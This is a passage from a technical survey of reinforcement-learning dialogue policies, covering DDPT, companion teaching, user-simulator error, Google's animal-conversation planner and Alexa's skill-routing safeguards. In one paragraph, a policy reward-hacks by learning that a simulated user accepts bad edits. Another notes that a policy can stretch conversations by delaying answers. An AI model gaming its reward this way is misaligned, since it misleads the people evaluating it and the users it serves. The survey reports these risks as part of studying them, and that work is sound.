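If the user asks only about trains, $D$ has one member, so the fraction equals 1 and the probability of choosing trains is $p$. A policy that learned from hotel conversations to stay on the user's subject 90% of the time will therefore choose trains 90% of the time when it first encounters them, however badly the vectors match. The gate still depends on the tracker detecting that the user has mentioned trains.

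DDPT also follows a few hand-written rules that training cannot override. For example, it cannot tell a user that no hotels are available when the database contains some. Another rule restricts the separate booking actions to hotels and restaurants, so a developer who adds a new bookable domain would have to revise that rule.

### Replaying old conversations with CLEAR

DDPT learns with CLEAR, an algorithm that Rolnick and colleagues published in 2018. It stores past conversations and keeps training on them alongside the new ones. In this study, each update worked as follows:

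1. After every two new dialogues, the algorithm drew a batch of 64. About 20% of the batch came from the most recent dialogues and 80% from the store.
2. It estimated whether each action had turned out better or worse than expected, and raised or lowered that action's probability accordingly.
3. For the stored dialogues, it added a penalty if the policy's action probabilities had moved away from those it had when the dialogue took place. A second penalty did the same for its predictions of future reward.

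Training on recent dialogues helps the policy adapt, and the stored dialogues and penalties help it retain what it learned earlier. Because an earlier version of the policy produced the stored dialogues, learning from them requires importance weights, which can become extreme in long conversations. CLEAR limits these weights by capping each step's ratio at 1 when it estimates how well a conversation went. This makes the estimates steadier but introduces some bias.

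The store held 5,000 dialogues. Once it was full, the algorithm replaced entries at random so that every past dialogue was equally likely to remain. By the end of a run of 16,000 dialogues, each had about a 31% chance of still being stored.

Replay relies on old behaviour still being correct. If hotels begin to require a deposit, the stored conversations will keep training the policy to book without one, and the penalties will slow its adjustment. Geishauser and colleagues added new domains in their experiments but did not test changes to existing ones.

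### Measuring forgetting and transfer

Let $m_{i,k}$ be the policy's success rate on domain $i$ after it has finished training stage $k$. For a single training run, the forgetting of domain $i$ by the end of a later stage $j$ is

$$F_{i,j} = \max_{k<j} m_{i,k} - m_{i,j}$$

If a policy's success rate in the hotel domain peaked at 0.85 and fell to 0.70 after training on the train domain, forgetting is 0.15. A negative value means the later training improved the older skill.

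Zero-shot transfer measures a policy's success on a domain before it has trained on that domain. The score is $Z_{i,j} = m_{i,j}$, where the policy has just trained on domain $j$ but has not yet trained on domain $i$. For example, a policy that has trained on hotels but not on trains, and completes 60% of conversations about trains, has a transfer score of 0.60. Geishauser and colleagues averaged both measures over domains, stages and five runs. The transfer score does not subtract the success an untrained policy achieves by chance, which was 0.34 for DDPT.

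### Results in simulation and with people

The experiments used five domains from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about visiting a city: hotels, restaurants, trains, taxis and tourist attractions. The policy trained on 2,000 simulated dialogues for each of the first three, which involve bookings, and 1,000 for each of the other two. It then repeated all five, for a total of 16,000 dialogues. A rule-based program played the user.

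Geishauser and colleagues compared DDPT with two other designs trained with the same algorithm. One used the conventional vector, and the other learned its own vectors for domains and slots and averaged them across domains. They tested three orders of domains, since the order might matter.

| Policy | Forgetting: easy first | Hard first | Mixed | Transfer: easy first | Hard first | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
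| Fixed positions | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Averaged vectors | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| DDPT | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

DDPT forgot almost nothing regardless of the order in which it learned the domains, but its transfer to new domains varied widely. Its success on trains before any train practice was 0.76 when attractions and taxis came first, and only 0.28 when hotels and restaurants did. This is probably because taxis and trains both involve a departure point and a destination. A company could not assume that a policy with a good average would handle the next domain the company added.

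Removing the gate lowered average transfer in the easy-first order from 0.73 to 0.43, and success in the train domain from 0.76 to 0.19. Geishauser and colleagues tested the removal only in this order, where DDPT had transferred best. DDPT also beat the alternatives with a second simulator, a neural network that imitates users.

They then hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to talk to three systems. The workers judged 77% of 296 dialogues with DDPT successful, against 45% of 258 with the fixed-position policy. They judged 81% of 278 dialogues successful with the third system, a set of policies trained separately on each domain, which had served as the upper limit in simulation. The difference between 77% and 81% was not statistically significant, but with samples this size the true gap could be as large as ten percentage points.

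The trial is good evidence that the finished policy worked with people as well as with a program. It did not test continual learning with people, because the policy had done all its learning in simulation and did not change while the workers used it. The workers were also paid testers, and nobody added a new domain during the trial.

Policies tended to give far more information than the user needed, and the simulated user ignored the surplus. Geishauser and colleagues already knew that people would not, so they subtracted 3 points from the reward for every action. A successful dialogue earned 80 points and a failed one lost 40. They also suspected that the fixed-position policy did badly in the trial partly because it often brought up the wrong domain, which does more harm with people, who get annoyed, than with a simulator.

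### A teacher for the first conversations

A policy that learned from real customers would fail many of them at the start. In *On-line Dialogue Policy Learning with Companion Teaching* (2017), Chen, Yang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University pointed out that this also undermines the learning, because disappointed users leave and stop giving feedback. They proposed that a human teacher sit in on the early conversations.

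The teacher can give the policy extra reward or punishment after each action, which speeds up learning but comes too late to spare the customer a bad reply. The teacher can also replace the policy's action with a better one before the customer sees it, and the policy then learns from the result as though it had chosen that action itself. Chen and colleagues combined the two methods and trained a simple model to predict what the teacher would do, so that the policy kept receiving extra rewards and penalties after the teacher had left.

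They tested the idea on restaurant searches, allowing the teacher to supervise 1,500 turns. After 500 dialogues, the combined method had a success rate of nearly 70%, about 22 points above a policy without a teacher. But both the customers and the "human" teacher were simulated, and the teacher was an existing policy with a success rate of 78%. Real teachers get tired, disagree with one another and cost money. Because of the cost, *Affordable On-line Dialogue Policy Learning* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2017) added economy to the requirements.

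In *Agent-Aware Dropout DQN for Safe and Efficient On-line Dialogue Policy Learning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the human with three hand-written rules, which can be consulted freely. The rules succeeded in only 69.5% of dialogues, so the policy needed a way to stop following them as it improved. The solution used dropout, which switches off a random part of a neural network (here a fifth of the units in each hidden layer). The policy runs 32 times on the same situation, with different units switched off each time, and each run picks an action. If 24 of the 32 runs pick the same action, the policy takes that action, and its certainty is 24/32, or 0.75.

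The rules determine the action more often the further the policy's average certainty over recent dialogues is below a threshold. The policy also stores the teacher's examples separately and replays them less often as it becomes more certain. Teaching ends once the average has stayed above the threshold for long enough.

Chen and colleagues measured safety by adding up the shortfall in every dialogue in which performance was below an acceptable level:

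$$L = \sum_{e} \max(0,\; S_a - S_e)$$

Here $S_e$ is the success rate around dialogue $e$, and $S_a$ is the acceptable rate, set at the rules' own 69.5%. The total is roughly the number of successful conversations lost by using a learning policy instead of the rules. Over 10,000 simulated dialogues, this total was 1,043 for an ordinary learning policy, 258 for one that used the 32 votes without a teacher, and 19 for the full method. The full method's final success rate was 75.1%, well above the teacher's.

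These are large improvements, although the measure counts every failure equally, however bad it was. The method would also need changes before it could handle a new domain. It decides whether to call the teacher based on the policy's average certainty over many dialogues, so a single request the policy is unsure about does not bring the teacher back. Teaching also ends permanently, so if the company added trains a month later, the policy would have to handle them without the teacher, even if its 32 votes were scattered across every available action. A network can also be confidently wrong about something unfamiliar, in which case the votes would agree.

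Chen and colleagues also used the learning policy to improve the rules. They studied where the two disagreed and found that the policy tended to ask for the area when the user had given only one other detail. They added this to the rules and changed when the system should confirm what it had heard. The revised rules succeeded in 75.3% of simulated dialogues, close to the policy's 76.7%. For a task this small, a company could let a policy explore in simulation and then release rules that a person can read and check.

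### When the simulated user is wrong

All of these policies learned from simulated users. Many newer ones do too, with a language model playing the user. The alternative is to train on logs of real conversations. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* that both approaches train a policy on the wrong conversation histories, and that the resulting error can grow with the square of the conversation's length.

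A tutor trained on logs of expert conversations may make a small mistake in its first reply. A real student would then express confusion, and the conversation would no longer resemble the logs, in which an expert handled each step well. The tutor has never practised recovering from its own mistakes, so it is likely to make another.

To put this in numbers, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the average difference at turn $t$ between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that produced the logs. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the conversation histories that the two policies have reached by then. Each turn can add at most $\varepsilon_t$ to the difference in histories:

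$$\Delta_{t+1} \le \Delta_t + \varepsilon_t$$

A deviation in the first turn can therefore affect the reward in every later turn, a deviation in the second can affect all but one, and so on. If no turn's reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, adding up these effects over $H$ turns gives

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi')| \le R_{\max}\,\big[\,H\varepsilon_0 + (H-1)\,\varepsilon_1 + \cdots + 2\,\varepsilon_{H-2} + \varepsilon_{H-1}\big]$$

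where $J$ is the expected total reward of the new policy $\pi$ or the old policy $\pi'$. With a deviation of 0.02 per turn and a maximum reward of 1, the limit is 0.56 for a conversation of 7 turns and 2.10 for one of 14. Doubling the length nearly quadruples it.

Training with a simulated user solves this problem, because the policy is trained on the consequences of its own mistakes. But the simulator introduces its own error. If the policy proposes a bad edit to a document, a person would reject it, but a language model playing the user may politely accept it, and the policy learns that bad edits succeed. This is a form of reward hacking. Wang and colleagues derive the same inequality for this case, with $\varepsilon_i$ replaced by $\delta_i$, the difference between how real and simulated users respond at turn $i$.

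The mathematics is correct, but it gives an upper bound on the error, not an estimate. The first inequality bounds differences in either direction, so it also allows for a new policy that is much better than the old one. Errors do accumulate over a conversation, but the bound grows quadratically only if there is a reward at every turn. If the only reward comes at the end, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same reasoning gives a bound of $R_{\max}\sum_i \varepsilon_i$, which doubles when the conversation doubles in length.

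Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to edit documents and help with mathematics problems. They calibrated a simulator by training it to imitate users in recorded conversations. They then compared training the model with the calibrated simulator, training it with the uncalibrated simulator, and training it on fixed logs. The editing score measures overlap with a reference document on a scale of 0 to 100.

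| Training | Editing score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed logs | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

The most convincing result is that training with the uncalibrated simulator left the model worse at editing than no training. Calibrating the simulator removed this harm. The calibrated simulator's advantage over fixed logs in editing was smaller than the variation between runs, and so was its advantage over the uncalibrated simulator in mathematics.

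The paper describes calibration as matching human behaviour, but no people took part. The recorded "users" were a much larger language model, with 235 billion parameters, which also played the user in the tests and judged the mathematics answers. The experiment supports the argument by showing that a policy does better when the simulated user it trains with resembles the one it is tested with. It does not show how closely either simulated user resembles a person.

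A company that is about to add a domain has no real transcripts from it to calibrate a user simulator on. Even for older domains, the transcripts describe past users. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simulator trained by imitation may respond poorly when an exploring policy leads the conversation into situations the transcripts don't cover. Cursor cites the difficulty of simulating users as a reason for training its coding agent on real users.

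### Google's planner and live users

Several years earlier, Google had tried a learned policy on real users in the part of Google Assistant that talks about animals (Cohen, Ryu and colleagues, 2022, *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*). Other programs proposed facts, sounds, quizzes and questions, and the policy chose among them. The options changed at every turn, so the policy had to score whichever ones it was given, much as DDPT scores a new action.

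A dozen paid raters produced about 20,000 conversations with an older version and rated each utterance in them from −3 to 7. The older version looked for the utterance with the best immediate rating. The new policy learned to estimate $Q(x,a)$, the total of present and future ratings after saying $a$ in situation $x$, by making it match

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_{x'}} Q(x', a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate rating, $x'$ is the next situation and $A_{x'}$ contains only the utterances actually on offer there. This allows the policy to accept a lower rating now for a better conversation later. It might ask which animal the user would like to hear about next, even though the user may not be interested.

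Raters first held 200 conversations with each of eight versions and scored them. In December 2021 and January 2022, Google tested the versions on small random groups of Assistant users, alongside a group that got the older policy. Users could not tell which one they had.

| Version | Raters' score | Conversation length | Positive feedback | Negative feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later deployed | 5.17 | +30% | +32% | −18% |
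| Raters' favourite | 6.53 | −0.7% | −6% | +27% |

The last three columns give the change relative to the older policy, which the raters had scored at 5.67. The raters gave their lowest score to the version that did best with the public, and their favourite did slightly worse with the public than the older policy. Cohen and colleagues suggest that raters judge one reply at a time and so prefer a cautious system that real users find dull. Estimates from old logs would also have led a company to release the wrong version, since they gave one of the highest scores to a version that later received 20% less positive feedback than the older policy.

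The live experiment measured the number of turns, whether users went along with the bot's questions, and whether they said things like "thank you" or "shut up". Refusals of the bot's suggestions more than doubled with the winning version, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to its asking more questions. The fall in negative feedback supports that explanation, but such remarks were at least ten times rarer than other replies, and the paper gives no margins of error for the live results. The experiment did not measure whether users learned anything or found the longer conversations worthwhile. Conversation length is a risky target for a company that profits from users' attention, because a policy can also prolong a conversation by delaying an answer.

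Google trained the policy beforehand and kept it fixed during the test, so the experiment shows how an offline policy performs with the public, not whether learning from live users is safe. The policy also did not have to handle a new domain, because the Assistant's other software took over whenever someone asked about the weather. Random assignment meant that any change in the public over those two months affected all the groups alike. This makes the comparison fair, but the experiment cannot show whether the best version would still be best with a different public.

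## Amazon Alexa: controlled updates on live traffic

Google kept its planner fixed while the public used it. Amazon went further with its voice assistant, Alexa, retraining a learned policy on customers' requests every week and releasing each new version to some of those customers. The policy chose which of Alexa's many programs should handle a request, but did not write the replies. Amazon tested this system in the early 2020s and has since rebuilt Alexa around large language models, so this section mostly describes an older system.

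### Choosing which program answers

Amazon calls each of these programs a skill. One skill plays music, another answers factual questions and another handles shopping. Early Alexa customers often had to name the skill they wanted. All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025) calls this habit "familiar but unnatural". Alexa had to choose a skill when the customer didn't name one.

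*Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (Kachuee, Nam and colleagues, 2022) describes how Alexa handled a spoken request. Speech recognition turned the recording into text. A language-understanding component then produced a ranked list of interpretations, each with an intent, such as playing a song or buying a product. The skill router picked one interpretation and one skill, and that skill carried out the request. The router's state was the text, the interpretations and signals such as device type, and its action was the chosen pair. Its reward was a satisfaction score, which Amazon computed from customers' explicit and implicit feedback and the outputs of other machine-learning models.

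Choosing the right skill for a request can be hard. Amazon's older router sent "what is the best seasoning for mahi-mahi" to the shopping skill and "get some cheeto puffs" to the skill that answers questions.

The number of skills made the problem worse. Alexa had about 13 when it launched in 2014, according to Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript of a talk by Amazon staff. By 2023 there were thousands, with new ones arriving every day. Handwritten routing rules could not keep up. Paying people to label requests was slow and expensive, and often no single label was right because several skills could serve the same request.

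Amazon had already found one way to learn without labels. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019) describes a system that looked for successful rephrasings of failed requests and used them to rewrite similar requests from other customers. It ran for more than nine months, served millions of people and reduced what Amazon calls customer friction by over 30%. But rephrasings cover only some failures because, as Kachuee and colleagues point out, a customer may give up instead.

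Testing was another bottleneck. Amazon traditionally ran a long A/B test before each release, giving a random group of customers the new version while another group kept the old one. The mix of skills and requests could change before the test finished. Amazon also had a shortage of test slots, which restricted even Kachuee and colleagues' experiment.

The Alexa team wanted to release router updates often, without waiting for an A/B test each time, but did not want the router to learn after every request. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Contextual Bandit Exploration* (Kachuee and Lee, 2022) explains that live learning is unsuitable for a business-critical system because each updated policy has to pass extensive tests before release.

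Amazon treated each request as a separate decision, a simplification called a contextual bandit. This avoids the huge importance weights that long conversations produce, because each request's weight is a single ratio, not a product of many. But the router doesn't account for how its choices affect later requests. If Alexa keeps mishandling requests for the news, some customers will stop asking for it, and the log will contain fewer failures.

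### A copying model and a reward-seeking model

A model that only seeks reward can change its behaviour abruptly between updates. It might improve the average while making a rare kind of request worse, or try out alternatives so aggressively that many customers have a bad week before the next release. Kachuee and colleagues therefore combined two models in a *hybrid policy*. Each update works as follows:

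1. Amazon collects a log of requests that the current policy handled.
2. It trains a copying model to predict which action the current policy chose, regardless of whether the customer was satisfied.
3. It trains a reward-seeking model on the log, using importance weighting to estimate which choices satisfy customers.
4. For each intent, it measures how closely the reward-seeking model agrees with the current policy.
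5. It calculates what share of that intent's requests the copying model must handle to keep the agreement above a chosen floor.
6. When a customer makes a request, the system picks one of the two models at random, using the share for that intent.

Agreement here means the overlap between two sets of probabilities. For intent $j$, with current policy $\pi_0$ and reward-seeking model $\pi$, it is

$$\kappa_j = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim j}\Big[1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_0(a \mid s)|\Big]$$

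Suppose the current policy sends a request to the music skill with probability 0.9 and to the question-answering skill with probability 0.1, while the reward-seeking model uses 0.7 and 0.3. The two differences of 0.2 add up to 0.4. Half of that is 0.2, and subtracting it from 1 gives an agreement of 0.8.

If $\tilde\kappa$ is the floor, the copying model's share of requests is

$$\rho_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \kappa_j \ge \tilde\kappa \\[4pt] \dfrac{\tilde\kappa - \kappa_j}{1 - \kappa_j} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

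If agreement is 80% and the floor is 90%, the copying model must take a share of (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5, or half the requests. Decisions on that half match the current policy 100% of the time and decisions on the other half match it 80% of the time, for an average of 90%. A floor of 99% would raise the copying model's share to 95%.

The formula assumes that the copying model copies perfectly. If it matches the current policy only 96% of the time and handles half the requests, agreement is 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.88, which is below the floor. Kachuee and colleagues report that their copying model was very accurate, but it would probably be least accurate for rare intents, where it has few examples to learn from.

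The random choice between models also blocks good and bad changes equally. If the reward-seeking model has found ten better routes and a terrible one, giving that model a share of 0.5 halves the use of all eleven. And a customer who makes the same request twice may get a different skill the second time.

The floor limits how much behaviour can change in one update, but changes can add up over many updates. Amazon planned to retrain the reward-seeking model more often than the copying model, for example daily rather than weekly. The logs used to retrain the copying model would include some of the reward-seeking model's choices, so the copying model would gradually learn them too. With a 99% floor and one full update a week, a policy's agreement with its original behaviour could fall by up to 52 percentage points in a year.

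### Deciding whether to release

Before releasing an update, Amazon ran a separate off-policy evaluation for each intent, so that a large improvement in music could not hide a decline in shopping. The main metrics were the expected satisfaction score, the agreement with the current policy, and how often the new policy would choose something other than its top-scoring action. Amazon measured agreement separately for requests that had gone well and those that had gone badly, since an update should change more of the decisions on the bad ones.

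Another metric was the average importance weight, which should be close to 1. If the new policy favours actions that the old one almost never took, the log contains few or no examples of them, and the average tends to fall below 1. Engineers can tell from a low average that they shouldn't trust the other estimates.

Experts then set guardrails on these numbers, especially for the intents that mattered most to the business. The system released an update automatically if it stayed within the guardrails; otherwise, it aborted the release and a person investigated. Kachuee and colleagues also insisted on measuring satisfaction after each release, because off-policy estimates are noisy and capping the importance weights can bias them.

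### The live test

The main test involved about 6 million customers. A control group kept the older router, which had learned from rephrased requests. The other group received a new hybrid policy each week for four weeks, with at least 90% agreement required for each intent. Each weekly result was based on about 40 million requests.

| Update | Predicted satisfaction | Agreement with the older router | Actions other than the top-scoring one |
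|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.37% | 98.06% | 0.26% |
| 2 | 93.41% | 98.01% | 0.28% |
| 3 | 93.88% | 97.75% | 0.14% |
| 4 | 93.75% | 97.71% | 0.13% |

The table gives the estimates from logs. In live traffic, the hybrid policies satisfied customers more than the older router did, and their advantage generally grew from week to week. The correlation between predicted and measured satisfaction was 0.89. The predictions were often wrong about the exact level, but they were good at showing which version would do better. Estimates from logs were much less reliable for Google's animal conversations, where they favoured a version that the public disliked. Routing is an easier case because each decision stands alone and the new policies made the same choice as the old one about 98% of the time.

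The fourth update did worse than the third, as the evaluation had predicted. Amazon released it anyway because the predicted decline was within the guardrails' tolerance. Without some tolerance, random noise would block many harmless updates. But if each version only has to be almost as good as the previous one, several small declines can add up to a large one without any update violating a guardrail.

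An average over 40 million requests can also hide serious failures. An intent that accounts for one request in 10,000 receives about 4,000 requests a week, but a policy that got them all wrong would lower the average by at most 0.01 percentage points. This is why individual intents have their own guardrails, although these only help if the experts have defined the right intents.

The test supports frequent retraining more strongly than the copying model. The control group used a different learning method, and no group received the reward-seeking model alone, so the results don't show how much harm the copying model prevented. Because test slots were scarce, Kachuee and colleagues also kept the same copying model for all four weeks, and it imitated the older router throughout. An earlier 49-day trial included seven updates of the reward-seeking model and two of the copying model. Customers'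 dissatisfaction fell steadily, but technical problems disrupted the update schedule.

The new router correctly sent the mahi-mahi question to the question-answering skill and the request for Cheetos to shopping, but it wrongly sent "what is the best song in the world" to a skill that finds music. The older router had correctly treated that request as a question.

### Different limits for different domains

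In *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, Kachuee and Lee (2023) gave each domain its own limits on how much an update could change the policy, because mistakes are more serious in some domains than in others. Sending a shopping request to the wrong skill may cost Amazon a sale, while playing the wrong song briefly annoys the user. Kachuee and Lee count any change from the current policy as exploration, even if the new policy predicts with high confidence that the change is an improvement.

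Their method needs no copying model. It trains a single router to seek reward while keeping its agreement with the current policy, $R$, within a range for each domain $k$:

$$c_k^{\min} \le R \le c_k^{\max}$$

The lower limit protects customers from abrupt changes. In one set of limits that Kachuee and Lee tested, it was strictest for shopping, home automation and notifications. The upper limit forces the router to try something new, and they used it for music and general knowledge, where they thought Alexa would benefit from more exploration.

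During training, the router pays a penalty for breaking a limit. For the lower limit, the penalty is

$$e^{u_k}\max(0,\; c_k^{\min} - R)$$

where $u_k$ controls how severe the penalty is for that domain. If the limit is 0.99 and the agreement is 0.95, the shortfall is 0.04. With $u_k = 0$ the penalty is 0.04, and with $u_k = 5$ it is about 5.9. A penalty that is too weak has little effect, and one that is too strong stops the router from learning.

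Kachuee and Lee adjusted the penalties during training. The program copies the router, trains the copy for one step with the current penalties, and checks on other data how badly the copy breaks the limits. It then changes the penalties in the direction that would have reduced the violations, and trains the real router with the new penalties. All domains count equally in the check, because otherwise the program could do well by keeping to the limits in busy domains and ignoring rare ones.

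They compared this with two simpler methods on about 40 million logged requests from 27 domains. One used a constant penalty, and the other kept raising the penalty while violations continued. The table shows each method's average reduction in violations across domains, compared with a router trained without limits.

| Limits | Constant penalty | Rising penalty | Adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
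| Same minimum everywhere | 63.7% | 63.3% | 75.9% |
| Stricter for critical domains | 50.1% | 37.9% | 60.6% |
| Stricter, plus forced exploration | 28.4% | 61.5% | 78.2% |

The limits slightly lowered estimated satisfaction, from 89.45% without them to 88.94% with the adjusted penalty under either of the first two sets of limits. It fell to 88.41% when the router also had to explore. Training with limits also added two to three times the usual amount of computation.

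Kachuee and Lee then compared their router with the hybrid policy on live traffic. Each ran for a week against the existing router, with about 3 million customers in each group and a target of 99% agreement in every domain. The hybrid policy changed satisfaction by −0.01%, which was not statistically significant. Their router raised satisfaction by a statistically significant 0.19% and had 38% fewer violations.

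The new router also changed fewer decisions, agreeing with the existing router on 99.11% of requests, compared with 98.13% for the hybrid policy. The likely explanation is that a router trained under a limit learns to make its few allowed changes where they help most, whereas the hybrid policy lets changes through at random. The comparison is indirect, though, because the two routers ran in separate phases.

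The hybrid policy's average of 98.13% fell short of its target of at least 99% in every domain. The average should not have been that low if the copying model had been perfect and live traffic had matched the data used to set the shares. Imperfect copying may be the cause, but so may the measurement, because two routers that choose at random will sometimes differ even when their probabilities are identical.

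Kachuee and Lee report that Amazon put the new method into production. However, the live test used the same limit for every domain, and they tested separate limits for shopping and music only on old logs. They also acknowledge that experts must choose the limits by hand and that the boundaries between domains are somewhat arbitrary.

### Using past incidents to vet updates

Domain limits are still too coarse to catch some failures. A single important request can fail while the rest of its domain works, and the satisfaction score may not be reliable enough to reveal the problem. Amazon learned of such cases from incident reports, and engineers usually responded with a hot-fix, a rule that took the affected requests away from the learned router and handled them separately.

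Hot-fix rules accumulated. They also depended partly on the router's output, so retraining the router could stop an old rule from matching the requests it was written for. *Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems* (Ahuja, Kachuee and colleagues, 2023) proposed keeping examples from each incident and testing every new router on them. Each example recorded either a wrong action that the router must not repeat or the right action that it must choose.

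A failed example matters only if the request will reach the router. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the router will get an example wrong and a 5% chance that the hot-fix will let the request through. The chance that both happen is at least 0.99 + 0.05 − 1 = 4%. If the chance that the hot-fix lets the request through is 60%, the minimum rises to 59%. The system blocks the update when this minimum is above a threshold, and an engineer corrects the hot-fix.

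Ahuja and colleagues chose the minimum overlap to avoid blocking updates unnecessarily, but this choice makes the check very lenient. If a failure and a leak through the hot-fix each have a 50% probability, the minimum overlap is zero and the update passes. If the two events were independent, however, customers would see the failure a quarter of the time.

Ahuja and colleagues also trained the router on the examples so that they could remove the hot-fixes. They gave right actions the highest possible reward and wrong actions the lowest. To keep the router from memorising the examples, they added random noise to its internal representation of each one. The examples contributed 20% of the training signal.

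The collection had only about 50 examples from 10 to 15 incidents, compared with about 90 million ordinary requests. Retraining corrected 70% of the training examples that the router had got wrong, including 71.42% of those that recorded a wrong action and 66.6% of those that recorded a right one. These percentages match 5 out of 7 and 2 out of 3, so the result may rest on only about ten failures. The router also handled all the examples held back for testing, which shows that it could generalise to similar requests. But these examples came from the same incidents as the training examples, so they don't show whether it would avoid a new kind of incident.

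In a live A/B test, satisfaction was 87.80% with the extra training and 87.81% without it. The difference was not significant, so the test found no sign that the training harmed other requests. It did not measure whether the method reduced recurring incidents, which was its purpose. Amazon nevertheless had the system in production by the time the paper appeared.

### When the old behaviour is wrong

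All these safeguards treat past behaviour, or past judgements about it, as a guide to what customers want now. This works well when the main danger is a bad update, but badly when the customers or skills have changed and the old behaviour has become the problem.

Suppose, for illustration, that an intent receives 100,000 requests a week. The existing route satisfied nearly all of these customers until recently, but now it satisfies only 30%, while a popular new skill satisfies 90%. With a floor of 99%, each update can move at most another 1% of the requests to the new skill. If Amazon retrains both models every week, the change takes 100 weeks and leaves nearly 3 million more requests unsatisfied than switching at once would. With a floor of 90%, it takes 10 weeks and leaves 270,000 more unsatisfied.

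The strict floor does better if the old route is still right and the new one is wrong. A floor of 99% then exposes 1,000 requests to the error in the first week, compared with 10,000 under a floor of 90%. No single floor is best in both situations, and the company cannot tell from the agreement score which situation it is in.

Retraining the copying model is essential in this example. If it stayed frozen, as in Kachuee and colleagues' four-week test, a 90% floor would keep close to nine requests in ten on the old route however many updates followed, so it would limit the total change as well as its speed.

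An engineer who notices the change can lower the floor for that intent or write a hot-fix, but noticing it may take a while because the router rarely tries alternatives. By the fourth week of the live test, it chose something other than its top-scoring action in only 0.13% of cases, which would be about 130 of the 100,000 requests. Kachuee and Lee's forced exploration would help, but only in domains where someone had required it. High-confidence guarantees limit the likely loss of reward instead of the amount of change, so they would allow a large change if the evidence for it was good enough.

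Incident examples can also go out of date. The right skill for a request in January may no longer exist by June, and a test that still requires it would count a correct update as a failure. After the system went into production, Ahuja and colleagues found it difficult to decide when to retire old examples. An expert has to choose the examples and later judge which ones still apply.

### What Alexa+ uses now

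Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025 and described it as "rebuilt from the ground up". Large language models now do much of the old router's work, choosing among "experts", Amazon's term for groups of systems, software functions and instructions for particular kinds of task.

In the talk that Kazuya transcribed, the Amazon engineer Luu Tran describes a customer asking Alexa to tell them if the dog has not been fed by noon. The language model must choose between the notification, reminder and calendar experts, then pick one of that expert's functions and fill in details such as the time and the message. Tran considers the choice of expert probably the most difficult and important step, because the system can rarely recover from a mistake there. The rebuilt Alexa therefore still has the routing problem, and it must make more decisions for each request.

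Alexa+ also has to choose which model handles a request. Daniel Rausch, who runs Alexa, says in *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era* (2026) that the assistant relies on more than 70 models, which Amazon trains in different ways, including with reinforcement learning. The set of models changes too. TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026) reports, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, that Amazon has been moving requests from Anthropic's Claude to its own cheaper models. The documents also describe storing answers for reuse and making responses more predictable.

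Engineers can now change Alexa's behaviour by editing the instructions they give a language model, but this has side effects. Tran's team at first responded to errors by adding examples of correct choices, but accuracy fell as the examples accumulated, and the team had to remove many of them. Information about a customer's lights helped the model handle requests to turn them on but made it less accurate on requests for music. Tran compares this to squeezing a balloon, since fixing one area caused trouble in another. Amazon's earlier guardrails for each intent were meant to catch this kind of trade-off.

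Some of the new safeguards depend on what an action does rather than how much it differs from past behaviour. To save time, Alexa+ can let a small, fast model start on a request while a larger one checks its choice. If the larger model makes a different choice, the system discards the small model's work and follows the larger model. Tran warns that this is safe only when the early action is harmless or easy to undo. Amazon also checks the language models' inputs and outputs, and still uses simpler models for some tasks.

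Amazon kept Alexa+ in early access for nearly a year while it gathered feedback and added safeguards, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout*. Dataconomy reports that Amazon later upgraded some Prime members automatically, but those who preferred the original Alexa could return to it by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+". They had to accept or reject the whole upgrade, however.

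Customers have also changed their habits. Amazon (2026) said in October that its new versions of Alexa had hundreds of millions of users, who spoke to the assistant two to three times as much as before and gave it more complicated tasks. A model that copied the old router's choices would have been little help with many of these requests.

These accounts don't show whether Amazon kept the copying model, the limits for each domain or the incident tests, and they include no live results on how an update to Alexa+ affects different domains or groups of customers. Such results would matter because learned routers still fail in ways that averages can hide. *RouterWorld* (2026), a study of systems that choose between language models, found that routers trained with incomplete information can end up sending almost everything to one model. Answers may then get worse for some kinds of question or groups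 of users without the operators noticing.

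## Statistical safety guarantees when the environment changes

Amazon's guardrails limited how far an Alexa update could depart from earlier behaviour, which protects customers only while the earlier behaviour is right. A statistical guarantee can instead limit the chance that an update makes the system worse, but most such guarantees assume the future will resemble the logs. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020). Their method, SPIN, adds a safety test to Chandak's earlier forecasting method, which evaluates policies by the trend in their performance instead of their past average.

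### What SPIN promises

A company starts with a policy it trusts, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, and chooses a failure rate it can tolerate, $\alpha$. Let $\rho(\pi, k+\delta)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in a conversation that takes place $\delta$ conversations after the latest one, $k$. SPIN aims to choose a policy $\pi^{\text{new}}$ such that

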